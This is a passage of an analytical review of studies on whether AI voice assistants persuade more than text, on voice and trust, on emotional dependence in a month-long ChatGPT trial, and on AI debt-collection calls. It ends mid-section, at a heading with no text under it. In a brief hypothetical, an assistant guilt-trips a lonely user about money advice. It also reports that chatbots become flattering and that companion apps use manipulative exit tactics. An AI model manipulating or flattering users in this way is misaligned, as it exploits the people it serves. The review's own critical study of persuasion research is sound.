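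The audio version used a speech pipeline, and participants also saw a transcript. GPT-5 was instructed to keep its replies to 300 characters or about 30 seconds of audio, whichever was shorter. That is roughly 50 words, close to the limit that erased AI's lead over debaters in the typed experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. This rule would remove most of text's throughput advantage from a comparison between text and audio.

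The audio group had 24 people, the standard text group had 32, and a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic had nine. Both persuasion groups moved significantly further than the control group. Moore and colleagues reasonably conclude that language models can persuade in both text and audio, but these comparisons don't show whether the two effects are similar in size.

The size of the audio effect is uncertain. The reported test implies a 95% interval from about 40% to 160% of the estimate. If the estimate were 20 points, the interval would run from about 8 to 32 points.

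A direct comparison with text would be just as imprecise because people responded so differently. In another group of 84 people who typed with GPT-5, 44 moved by an average of only about 4 points, while the other 40 moved by an average of about 44. That split alone produces a standard deviation of about 20 points. With this much variation, the margin of error on the difference between the audio and text groups would be

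$$2.0 \times 20 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{24}+\frac{1}{32}} \approx 11 \text{ points}$$

The persuasive effects in the large text experiments were only about 10 to 14 points. Even if the audio and text groups had moved by exactly the same amount, voice could still be far more persuasive than text or lose most of the effect that text has.

To show that two effects are equivalent, researchers first have to decide how large a difference they can ignore, then estimate the difference precisely enough to rule out anything larger. Suppose a developer would ignore a difference of up to 2 points. If voice and text really are equally persuasive and the standard deviation is 20 points, the experiment would need about 1,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger difference.

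The experiment also has problems that more participants would not fix. Moore and colleagues collected data for some groups at different times and assigned people based on which groups still had room, so the text and audio groups may have differed from the start. Participants in the audio group also had a transcript, so they could reread an argument they had missed, which most people on a phone call can't do. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of adding voice to text than of replacing text with voice.

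In 1965, McGinnies had Japanese students read or hear an American speech about the Cuban missile crisis. Readers changed their opinions significantly and listeners didn't, but this did not show that text was more persuasive. When Chaiken later compared the two groups directly, the difference between them was not significant.

### How opposite effects can cancel out

Even a very large experiment could give the wrong impression if it reported only one average difference between voice and text. In Chaiken's experiment, audio moved people 0.81 points further than text with the easy version and 2.41 points less with the difficult one. If $p$ is the share of easy messages in a test, the average difference is

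$$\text{audio} - \text{text} = 0.81\,p - 2.41\,(1-p)$$

The average effect of the medium is zero when about 75% of the messages are easy. A developer who tested three easy messages and one difficult one would conclude that the medium makes no difference, even though it would change how persuasive each message was. The exact percentage is uncertain because it is calculated from uncertain estimates, but effects could also cancel across likeable and unlikeable voices, or across new and familiar subjects.

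Going by the same numbers, a text test could rank models in the wrong order for speech. If one model wrote like Chaiken's difficult version and another like the easy one, the first would be more persuasive in text, by 4.7 points to 2.9, but less persuasive in audio, by 2.3 to 3.8.

The political videos seem to contradict this, because Wittenberg and colleagues found that video's advantage was similar across all 72 clips and across viewers' ages, parties and levels of political knowledge. Their statistical method pulls the clips' estimates slightly towards the average, but that is unlikely to hide a reversal as large as Chaiken's. A better explanation is that the clips were all fairly easy to follow. Campaigns make ads for viewers who may be half listening, and a YouTube clip probably won't become popular if nobody understands it. An experiment that includes only messages made for the screen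 doesn't test what happens when someone reads a dense article aloud.

Typed AI replies are often closer to the dense article. The unconstrained AI's fact-heavy replies from the debater experiments would probably be less persuasive if a speech pipeline read them out word for word. A model that rewrote them in short sentences might be nearly as persuasive as the text, and could be more so if listeners liked its voice. A confused listener in a live conversation can also interrupt and ask for an explanation, which Chaiken's listeners couldn't do, so difficult language may reduce persuasion less there.

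A useful test would therefore vary the difficulty of the replies and the familiarity of the subject as well as the medium. The researchers would have to estimate how much the gap between voice and text changes from one kind of message to another, which takes four times as many people as estimating the gap itself with the same precision. An experiment with 1,700 people per group would grow from 3,400 participants to about 13,600, which is still less than a fifth of the number in the largest text study.

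## Whether a human-like voice raises trust, and whether trust changes beliefs

A common explanation for why speech might persuade people is that a human-like voice makes them trust the speaker, and this trust makes them believe what the speaker says. Either claim could be true of a voice product without the other. For example, a pleasant satnav voice may make drivers fond of the device without making them take a turn they know is wrong.

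Trust can mean thinking that a speaker is competent, feeling comfortable relying on it, or acting on its advice. Researchers measure all three, and a voice that increases one may not change the others.

### Spoken answers seem slightly more accurate

Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested the effect of adding a voice to a chatbot's written answers. They had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated language model 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same prewritten answers. About half the participants only read them, while the rest also heard a synthetic female voice say them.

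| What participants rated | Effect of adding the voice |
|---|---|
| How human-like the system seemed | Higher, by about 0.17 standard deviations |
| How accurate each answer was | Higher |
| How trustworthy the system was overall | No detectable effect |
| How risky it would be if an answer were wrong | No detectable effect |
| Whether they would check the answer elsewhere | No detectable effect |

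The gain in rated accuracy was small. The paper's coefficients imply that a typical participant had about a 33% chance of calling an answer "completely accurate" without the voice and 38% with it.

The gain is also less certain than the paper suggests. The standard error for the voice's effect on accuracy is 0.004, but each participant heard either the voice or nothing, so differences between participants alone should produce an error of at least

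$$\sqrt{\frac{2.44}{2165}} \approx 0.034$$

where 2.44 is the estimated variance between participants. The same calculation reproduces the errors that Cohn and colleagues report for the questions about risk and checking (0.03 and 0.04), so the accuracy figure is probably a software problem. With the larger error, the voice still raises rated accuracy, but by anything from about 1 to 8 percentage points.

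The experiment found no effect on trustworthiness, but it could easily have missed a small one. People who found the system more human-like also tended to find it more trustworthy, with a correlation of roughly 0.45. Even if that relationship were entirely causal, a voice that raised human-likeness by 0.17 standard deviations would raise trustworthiness by only about 0.07, and the experiment's margin of error was about 0.08. Part of the correlation also comes from how human-likeness was measured, because one of the five questions asked how competent the system seemed.

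The question about risk wasn't a good measure of trust either. It was about how much harm an error would do, and a wrong answer about medication is dangerous whether it is spoken or written.

Cohn and colleagues suggest that a voice could help people take up useful information, such as a treatment plan. Their results support only the narrower claim that people think a spoken answer is slightly more accurate. Participants were just as likely to say they would check it, and none of the system's answers were meant to change anyone's mind.

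### Choosing the meal that sounds better

OpenAI cited *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024) when it warned that people might trust GPT-4o's human-like voice too much. In the experiment, 101 people chose the more appealing of two meals, four times. For 73 of them, an older synthetic voice described one meal in each pair and a more natural one described the other. The remaining 28 heard the older voice describe both.

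People more often chose the meals that the natural voices described. The effect was small to medium, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. The test seems to count each of the 73 people twice, once for their choices in favour of the natural voice and once for their choices against it. Correcting for this raises the p-value from 0.033 to about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The natural voices also spoke faster, at 150 and 180 words a minute compared with 100 for the older voice, and another 50 listeners found them easier to understand. People may therefore have preferred the meals they could picture more easily. Dubiel and colleagues didn't measure trust, so we can't conclude that trust was the reason. They also cite a study by Do and colleagues in which people found a standard synthetic voice more trustworthy than a natural-sounding one.

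Participants rated how the assistant presented a meal as one of the least important influences on their choice. Those who thought the voice affected their choices were no more likely to follow the natural voice (correlation −0.02). The sample was small, so this is only weak evidence that listeners misjudge a voice's influence.

Changing the tone of a synthetic voice can have much larger effects, at least in the laboratory. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested female Mandarin voices with tones such as authority, friendliness and urgency. An authoritative tone raised the share of people choosing the target answer in a question-answering task from 22.7% to 77.3%, and the share choosing the target product in a shopping task from 2.9% to 61.7%. A stronger tone wasn't always better, and exaggerated urgency could put people off.

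Only 36 people took part, so the true effects could be much smaller. Participants may also have treated an emphatic tone as a hint about which option to choose. Someone with money at stake might be more suspicious.

Sounding confident may matter more than sounding human. *Voice Persuades* (2019) reports four experiments in which human speakers tried to persuade listeners through pitch, volume and other features of their speech. They influenced listeners' attitudes and choices even when listeners noticed the attempt, because they seemed more confident and no less sincere. This suggests that recognising a persuasive voice may not protect users, and that a developer could make a voice more persuasive without making it more human-like or warm.

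### Voices that resemble the listener's own

A voice product can adjust its voice to resemble the customer's, which few human salespeople can do. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, studies whether this would help. She measures similarity by timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices speaking at the same pitch and volume.

According to the University of Cincinnati news article *UC research* (2026), Hyun analysed more than 7,000 pitches on the television programme *Shark Tank* and found that entrepreneurs did better when their voices were similar to the investors' voices. She also analysed over 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. She couldn't obtain recordings of the people who gave money there, so she measured how close each campaigner's voice was to an average voice, and found that campaigners with more average voices did better.

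These data can't establish that the voice caused the success. A good microphone might lead the software to rate a Kickstarter campaigner's voice as more typical, and campaigners with good microphones might also run more professional campaigns. Hyun controlled for gender and pitch but did not randomly assign voices to campaigns.

She also ran four experiments with advertisements, in which people trusted similar-sounding speakers more. An earlier version of the work, in Hyun's 2023 dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?*, included five laboratory studies with human voices and AI imitations of them. Listeners were more likely to accept a recommendation from a similar voice, and trust seemed to account for the difference. Of all the evidence on voice and trust, this comes closest to showing that a voice can raise trust and that the added trust persuades people. However, the studies measured whether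 people accepted a recommendation, which is easier to influence than a political belief.

Similarity also seems to matter less when people have other information to judge by. On Kickstarter, an average voice helped less for campaigns that the site's staff had endorsed. Hyun told Nautilus, in *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), that similarity matters most when listeners have no other way to evaluate what they hear. A chatbot that supplies dozens of factual claims gives listeners plenty of other information, so a familiar voice may add less to it than to a short advertisement.

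Schanke, Burtch and Ray found in *Digital Lyrebirds* that people trusted a voice agent more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice, although Hyun thinks a voice could become creepy if it were too similar to the listener's. The study used an investment game, in which a player entrusts money to a partner who may not return it. The game gives stronger evidence of trust than a questionnaire, because players who misplace their trust lose money. But a player can trust a partner with money without agreeing with them about anything.

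NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* describes a study in which people were more resistant to misinformation from a voice assistant whose personality resembled theirs, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers think similarity made people listen more carefully and notice the attempt to persuade them. They want to see the result replicated, partly because only 27% of the sample was unvaccinated.

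If similarity persuades by making people listen more carefully, it should help a speaker with good arguments and hurt one with bad arguments. A developer who tested a matching voice only with accurate claims might then overestimate how well it would spread false ones.

### Enjoying a voice and following its advice

People may use a product more because they like its voice, even if they are no more likely to believe what it says. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, from the University of Kansas, reports that human-like voice qualities made voice assistants more enjoyable. Greater enjoyment was associated with less concern about security and less intention to stop using the assistant.

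Believing that an assistant is secure is different from believing what it says about taxes. It is also hard to show that enjoying an assistant makes people less worried about security, because researchers can randomly assign the voice people hear but not whether they enjoy it. People who worry little about security may find an assistant easier to enjoy.

A human-like voice could still increase a product's total influence by getting people to talk to it more. A persuasion score from one ten-minute session wouldn't capture this. If a pleasant voice doubled the number of conversations someone had without changing the effect of each one, the score would stay the same, but the product would have twice as many chances to influence them.

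Human-likeness doesn't always increase influence. *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (Georgia Tech) reports experiments in which human-like agents influenced behaviour less than robotic ones did. Participants became less likely to cooperate with the human-like agent over time, while cooperation with the robotic agent stayed steady. In the most realistic experiment, a self-driving car simulation, people didn't consistently obey either agent.

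A conversational style may give typed chatbots some of the trust that people attribute to voice. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. The researchers think that a conversational style weakens the common assumption that machines lack intuition and judgement. If so, speech may add less trust to a friendly chatbot than to a page of search results, and experiments that compare voice with non-conversational text would overstate what a company gains by adding speech to a chatbot.

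### Trust in an assistant that disagreed with experts

Even if a voice raises trust, the explanation works only if trust also changes beliefs. The most detailed recent test, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), used a text assistant. In the study, 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city that planned to build an automatic flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, at the expense of other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

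They then chatted with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Its underlying arguments were the same for everyone, but its style varied at random between participants. A warm version used greetings, praise and emojis. A personalized version explained the arguments with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. Other participants got both features or neither.

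Afterwards, participants made the decision again and gave a new confidence rating. Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion as

$$\text{confidence change} = \text{confidence before} - \text{confidence after}$$

Someone whose confidence in the experts fell from 70 points to 55 would score 15, so a positive score means the person lost confidence in the experts. It doesn't show that they became more sure of their own opinion or agreed with the assistant about the budget. It also isn't a persuasive effect in the usual sense, because the experiment had no control group, but the comparisons between styles are still fair.

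The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding warmth alone or personalization alone reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points. Adding both reduced it by about 4 points, which could be chance. The 7-point reductions are also uncertain, because they were smaller than the effects the experiment could reliably detect. They were no longer significant after Yazan and colleagues adjusted for the length and readability of the answers.

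Neither warmth nor personalization detectably changed trust. Yazan and colleagues had asked separately about emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people feel relying on an assistant, and competence trust, how capable they think it is. The two were related to confidence change in opposite directions:

$$\text{difference in confidence change} = 3.48\,C - 2.94\,E$$

Here $C$ and $E$ are the differences in competence trust and emotional trust between two otherwise similar people, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

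If these relationships were causal, a voice that made an assistant seem half a point more competent and changed nothing else would lower people's confidence in the experts by a further 1.7 points. A voice that raised only emotional trust by half a point would make the assistant about 1.5 points less persuasive. A voice that raised both by half a point would make it only about 0.3 points more persuasive, because the two effects would nearly cancel out.

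Emotional trust might have a negative effect because a cheerful assistant that seems to be trying to make friends may look less like an expert. But the opposite signs could also be partly a statistical artifact. The two kinds of trust had a correlation of about 0.77, so their separate estimates depended on the minority of people who, for example, thought the assistant was capable but didn't feel comfortable with it. Small changes in that minority could change both estimates considerably.

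Participants also answered the trust questions after they had made their decision, so persuasion may have raised trust and not the reverse.

After the chat, between 54% and 60% of the people in each group who had first approved the budget rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The assistant's style had no detectable effect on these decisions. People who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to reject the budget, but emotional trust had no detectable relationship with the decision.

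This suggests that a voice product is more likely to persuade people by seeming competent than by seeming warm. That fits the results on confident speakers and the feminism experiment, in which flattery went with higher ratings of the AI but not with larger changes of opinion. The finding may not apply to speech, however, because emojis and "Great question" are a crude kind of warmth, and a gentle tone of voice might not have the same drawback. People also had no prior opinion about the imaginary flood barrier, and someone who has already made up their mind about immigration may care less about how capable the assistant seems.

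### People argue less with an AI

Another line of research suggests that seeming human could make an AI less persuasive. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were chatting with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to persuade them of the opposite view.

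People argued less with the supposed AI and changed their minds more. Tomaino and his co-author Jung think people saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind, and that by arguing less they did less to defend their own views. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance.

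This mechanism doesn't require trust. Someone may think a chatbot is an unreliable machine, not bother to contradict it, and still come away with a slightly different opinion.

A voice that seems human might therefore restore people's resistance. If it sounds like a person with opinions, users may object and defend their views, as they would with a friend. The voice could then raise trust but lower persuasion. This inference comes from typed conversations and needs a direct test in speech.

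Even a natural voice may not make people argue with a voice assistant, because they normally know that they are talking to an AI. Tomaino, by contrast, changed what people believed about their partner. In the voice-clone experiments, according to a review on the legal website Jotwell, telling people that their partner was a bot didn't change the extra trust they placed in the clone. A voice can evidently affect people who know it is artificial, but those experiments didn't test whether it makes them argue.

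In Tomaino's account, people hold back because they think the AI can't change its mind, so sounding human may also be the wrong feature to look at. A typed chatbot that conceded a good point might invite more debate than a voice that sounded perfectly human but seemed to be reading from a script.

The question matters more as synthetic voices improve. TUN reports in *AI-Generated Voices Now Indistinguishable From Human Voices, New Study Finds* that researchers used commercially available software to make convincing voice clones from a few minutes of recordings. Live products still differ in how human they sound. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a large study of AI scam calls, people first listened to harmless conversations and rated a system by the company Sesame as significantly more human-like than OpenAI's voice mode or Google's Gemini. If a human-like voice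 does restore resistance to persuasion, a result for one company's voice may not apply to another's, even if their models make equally good arguments.

A good test would compare a natural voice with a flat synthetic one, using the same text model for both and telling everyone that they are talking to an AI. Comparing voice only with text wouldn't be enough, because people might argue more in speech just because objecting aloud takes less effort than typing. Researchers could count the objections in each transcript and measure opinions before and after. If the inference is right, people will argue more with the natural voice and change their minds less. If they trust the natural voice more, argue equally with both voices and change their minds more with the natural one, the trust explanation will have much better support than it has now.

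## A four-week trial of ChatGPT in text and in voice

An assistant that someone talks to every evening could gain influence slowly, as they come to miss its company and seek its opinion. Single-session experiments on voice and trust can't detect this.

OpenAI's warning about misplaced trust and emotional reliance comes from a passage in the GPT-4o system card on anthropomorphization, which means attributing human characteristics to things that aren't human. OpenAI thought GPT-4o's audio might make people more likely to do this. During early testing, some users spoke as if they had formed a bond with the model, saying things like "This is our last day together."

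Such remarks are weak evidence of attachment, since a tester may have been joking or playing a part. OpenAI considered the remarks harmless in themselves but called for research over longer periods. It also suggested that a relationship with an AI might reduce someone's need for human company, which could help a lonely person but damage healthy relationships.

### A month of daily conversations

Soon afterwards, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer study, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The final sample had 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. OpenAI describes the trial as preregistered and designed to identify the causal effects of features such as modality (text or voice).

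The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT:

- ordinary ChatGPT, by text only
- a neutral voice, with a prompt that made ChatGPT more professional
- an engaging voice, with a prompt that made it more responsive and expressive

They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people could discuss anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others got a non-personal topic each day, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Three versions and three types of conversation make nine groups, averaging 109 people each.

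Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes. The starting averages in the table show that most people had little emotional dependence on the chatbot, meaning they felt little need for it or distress without it.

| Outcome | Scale | Average at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 |
| Contact with other people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.45 |
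| Problematic use, such as compulsive use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 |

The trial took its starting scores for dependence and problematic use after a week of conversations, presumably because people can't depend on a chatbot they haven't used. If one version made people attached within a few days, the starting scores would already include that effect, and adjusting for those scores would hide it.

The trial also didn't isolate the effect of the voice's sound. The prompts for the two voices changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it said it, while the text group had no such prompt. A text group with the engaging prompt would have separated the effect of the words from the effect of the sound.

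### The first version's good news about voice

Fang and colleagues published a first version of the paper in March 2025. In that version, people who used voice did slightly better than people who typed. The table shows the differences from the text group at the end of the four weeks.

| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Contact with other people | no significant difference | +0.03 (not significant) |
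| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 |

These effects are small. The largest, the 0.11-point reduction in dependence, is about 0.15 standard deviations. The advantages also faded among people who used ChatGPT more each day. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less human contact and more problematic use than text.

The researchers revised the paper in October 2025 and changed their account of voice. The abstract of the new version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions. Conversation type may be an exception, because the body of the paper links personal conversations to significantly lower dependence. Text users still had somewhat higher predicted loneliness, dependence and problematic use than voice users, but the researchers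 now describe this only as a trend.

One reason for the change may be how the analysis handled usage time. The first version adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT each day, while the main regressions in the revised version adjust only for starting scores, age and gender.

Adjusting for time spent can bias the comparison between text and voice because the assigned version affected how long people used ChatGPT. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice group 5.56 and the engaging voice group 6.16. Six minutes a day was therefore typical in the engaging voice group, but a text user who spent that long was unusually keen. If keen users also tend to be lonelier or more attached, comparing people who spent the same time will make voice look better than it is.

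The first version also seems to overstate how precise its results were. Suppose the trial had 327 people per modality and the spread of loneliness scores stayed the same over the month. The standard error of the difference between two groups should then be about

$$0.77 \times \sqrt{1-0.88^2} \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{327}} \approx 0.029$$

where 0.77 is the standard deviation of loneliness and 0.88 is the coefficient linking people's first and last scores. But the p-value of 0.005 for the neutral voice implies an error of only about 0.014. The error for emotional dependence is also about half the expected size. Counting each person's four weekly surveys as if they came from four different people would halve the error in this way, but the paper describes a regression on the final scores alone, so the cause is unclear.

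With the larger error, the margin for a difference between voice and text is about 0.06 points for loneliness and 0.07 for both dependence and human contact. These margins make the revised result more informative than many null results. If five minutes a day of voice had made the average user 0.15 points more dependent than typing did, the trial would very probably have detected it.

Serious effects on a few people might barely change the average. If voice raised dependence by 2 points in 3% of users and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.06 points. The trial also gave a small amount of voice use to people who hadn't asked for it, 70% of whom had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. People who choose to spend an hour with a voice companion every night could react differently.

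### Who finished the month

The final 981 people were only 39% of the 2,539 who enrolled. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that uses the same trial, lists the reasons. Those left out include 644 people who missed daily tasks, 535 who didn't complete the survey at the start or end, and 101 who used the chatbot too little.

The voice and text groups lost some people for different reasons. For example, the researchers removed 29 people from the voice groups for typing when they were supposed to speak, a rule that didn't apply to the text group. This probably left the voice groups with fewer people who disliked talking to a machine. The 29 were only about 4% of the people in those groups, but some of those who dropped out may have done so because they also disliked it.

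The trial also had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. Loneliness and human contact both fell slightly across all nine groups over the month, but Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could have caused this. The season was the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect the comparison of voice with text.

A smaller trial did have a control condition. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, followed 183 people for 21 days and found that a companion chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it had affected their relationships more. That fits OpenAI's concern about anthropomorphization, but the study didn't randomize how human-like the chatbot seemed.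 People who wanted more social connection were also more likely to see it as human-like, and that desire may explain both why they saw it that way and why they reported larger effects.

### Why heavy use doesn't show harm

Both versions of the paper link heavier use to worse outcomes. In the first version, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, saw other people less, depended on the chatbot more and had more problematic use. Average daily use ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang et al., 2025) analysed 31,857 conversations from the trial along with data from ordinary ChatGPT users, and also found that very heavy use, such as the top tenth, was associated with signs of emotional dependence and less socializing.

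The researchers randomly assigned modality and conversation type, but people chose how long to continue beyond five minutes. Loneliness could therefore have led to longer use rather than resulted from it. Adjusting for loneliness at the start accounts for people who were already lonely, but not for someone whose partner leaves in the second week. That person may talk to ChatGPT for half an hour a night and finish the month lonelier than they began, even if the conversations helped.

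*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study suggests that loneliness leads people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this may then make them lonelier. According to the MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang and her colleagues didn't want people to conclude from their results that more use will necessarily cause harm.

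The trial partly tests whether extra minutes cause dependence. Random assignment to the engaging voice increased daily use by 1.8 minutes, or 42%, compared with text, but the engaging voice group finished the month, if anything, slightly less dependent than the text group. This suggests that not every extra minute makes people more dependent.

This is some evidence against a simple effect of time, though it doesn't rule one out. Listening to a reply takes longer than reading it, so the extra minutes may not have contained more conversation. A benefit of voice could also have offset the harm from longer use. A better test would randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

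### Whom people want to talk to about personal issues

Shi and colleagues used the same trial to study whether a month of conversations changed where people would turn for support. At the start and end, participants chose whom they would prefer to talk to about personal issues. They could select a chatbot, a person online, a person face to face or no preference, and could pick more than one.

Overall, the share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had talked about.

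| Assigned conversations | Chose a chatbot, start and end | Chose a person, start and end | Conversations mainly about emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% | almost none |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% | 9.6% |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% | 43.1% |

Compared with the non-personal group, which can act as a control, personal conversations raised the preference for a chatbot by 12.8 percentage points and lowered the preference for a person by 8.8 points. Open-ended conversations raised the preference for a chatbot by 10.7 points but had no significant effect on the preference for a person.

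The groups differed more at the start than chance would usually produce. If people had been randomly assigned to three groups of 327, starting figures as far apart as 20.2%, 24.9% and 31.6% would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The exclusions may have left different kinds of people in each group, or some people may have known their topic when they first answered. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preference and still found a clear effect. The personal group's figure also started high and rose further, whereas random fluctuation would tend to bring it down.

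Emotional support can't easily explain the whole pattern. The open-ended group had less than a quarter as many conversations about emotional support as the personal group, yet its shift towards chatbots was more than 80% as large. But a few such conversations may be enough to change someone's view of what a chatbot can do. People in the open-ended group also chose their own topics, so they may have raised personal matters when a chatbot's help was most welcome.

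Shi and colleagues found the same kind of shift after a single typed conversation. In two experiments, they randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. A chatbot evidently doesn't need a voice to attract people in this way.

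In these experiments, people rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. This is another reason to be cautious about the trial's null result for voice. Fang and colleagues assigned people to text or voice, so the trial can't show how attached people become to a voice they have chosen.

The table doesn't show whether voice strengthened the shift in preferences, which is a separate question from whether it increased dependence, because its figures combine people who typed with people who spoke. Shi and colleagues treat modality as irrelevant to their purpose. They adjust for it in their regressions and leave its effect on preferences to a supplement.

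About a third of participants had the engaging voice, whose prompt made ChatGPT more emotionally engaging. That makes a later claim by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) too strong. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues that ordinary conversations were enough to change people's preferences, without any special emotional design. The claim would need support from the text and neutral voice groups alone.

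The preferences are also self-reported, so someone who selects "chatbot" in a survey might still phone a friend after a bad day. Even in the personal group, 72% continued to choose a person. Because people could choose both, some may have started confiding in ChatGPT as well as the people they already confided in.

### How dependence could lead to influence

Emotional dependence could make a user easier to manipulate, because a person who fears losing a companion may go along with what it says without weighing its reasons. For example, an assistant might tell a lonely user that it feels hurt when they ignore its advice about money. This would make the advice harder to refuse without giving the user any better reason to follow it.

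Fang and colleagues measured how dependent people became on ChatGPT, but they didn't instruct it to change anyone's opinion or check whether the more dependent users were easier to persuade. The trial therefore only provides evidence about the first step of this route, which is whether voice makes people more dependent than text does. On average, at about five minutes of use a day, the trial detected no difference.

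Dependence might not make people easier to persuade. In Yazan and colleagues' text experiment, emotional trust was associated with slightly less persuasion once the researchers controlled for competence trust. But people who confide in an assistant give it information that a persuader could use. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more also tended to depend on it more, though this doesn't show which came first or whether either made them easier to persuade.

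The shift in preferences suggests that a chatbot could also gain influence without anyone becoming dependent on it. If people take more of their personal problems to a chatbot, it has more chances to influence decisions about their health, relationships or money. They may also be less likely to hear a second opinion from a friend.

A company could also use people's attachment to keep them using its product, without trying to change their opinions about anything else. Shi and colleagues argue that companies have an incentive to maximise time spent, messages and return visits, and that this can make chatbots flattering and overly agreeable. They also cite evidence that companion apps use manipulative tactics when people try to leave.

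Adding a persuasion test to a trial like this one would be fairly simple. At the end of the month, ChatGPT could try to persuade a random half of each group, with the other half as a control. Comparing the persuasive effect in the voice and text groups would show whether a month of speaking had made people easier to persuade than a month of typing. Everyone would need to have the final conversation in the same modality, to separate the effect of the past month from the effect of the voice itself.

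The trial would probably have to be larger, though. With 327 people per modality, each half would have about 163. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points and first and last ratings correlate at 0.8, the margin of error on the difference between the two persuasive effects would be

$$1.96 \times 25 \times \sqrt{1-0.8^2} \times \sqrt{\frac{4}{163}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$$

That margin is almost half of the roughly 10-point effect GPT-4o had in typed political conversations. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,700 people per modality, who would all have to keep up the conversations for a month.

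Even this experiment wouldn't show that dependence itself makes people easier to persuade, because a month of using voice could change other things, such as how well people follow spoken arguments. Researchers could compare more and less dependent users, but the more dependent ones might have been easier to persuade from the start. A short persuasion test on a different topic before the month began would help show whether they were.

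## Automated phone calls that asked people for money

Years before GPT-4o, companies were using automated voices to collect debts and sell products. These calls asked people to spend money, whereas changing an answer in an opinion survey costs nothing. In a Chinese study of debt collection, human callers collected clearly more than a machine. In a 2026 experiment conducted in typed text, an AI raised three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. The two studies differ in too many other ways to support the conclusion that AI persuades well in writing and badly aloud.

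### Human and AI debt collectors

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a company that lends to online shoppers in China. Its AI caller was far simpler than a modern chatbot. It told borrowers how much they owed, asked them to repay within two hours, and sorted their answer into one of seven categories, such as a promise to pay or a request for more time, each with scripted replies. It was easy to tell that the voice was not human.

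Every month, the company took a random 10% of borrowers who had missed a payment for the second time, leaving out very small debts. The AI called half of them from day 2 to day 5 after the missed payment, and people took over on day 6. People called the other half throughout. Choi and colleagues measured the value of repayments as a share of the overdue amount, counting later repayments slightly less.

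After the first day of calls, the AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers, or about a third less. By day 5, people had collected roughly 50% and the AI 38%, a gap of 12 points. After people took over the AI's cases, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.7 points after a year.

The company also had the AI permanently handle nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal remaining. Someone who owes 299 yuan is probably much like someone who owes 301, so comparing debts just below and just above the limit shows the effect of never having a person take over. The AI was 9 points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year. For borrowers with the best credit scores, the long-run gap was only about 2 points. Choi and colleagues suggest that these borrowers mostly need a reminder, which a machine can give, while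 the others need persuading.

### Why people paid the human callers more

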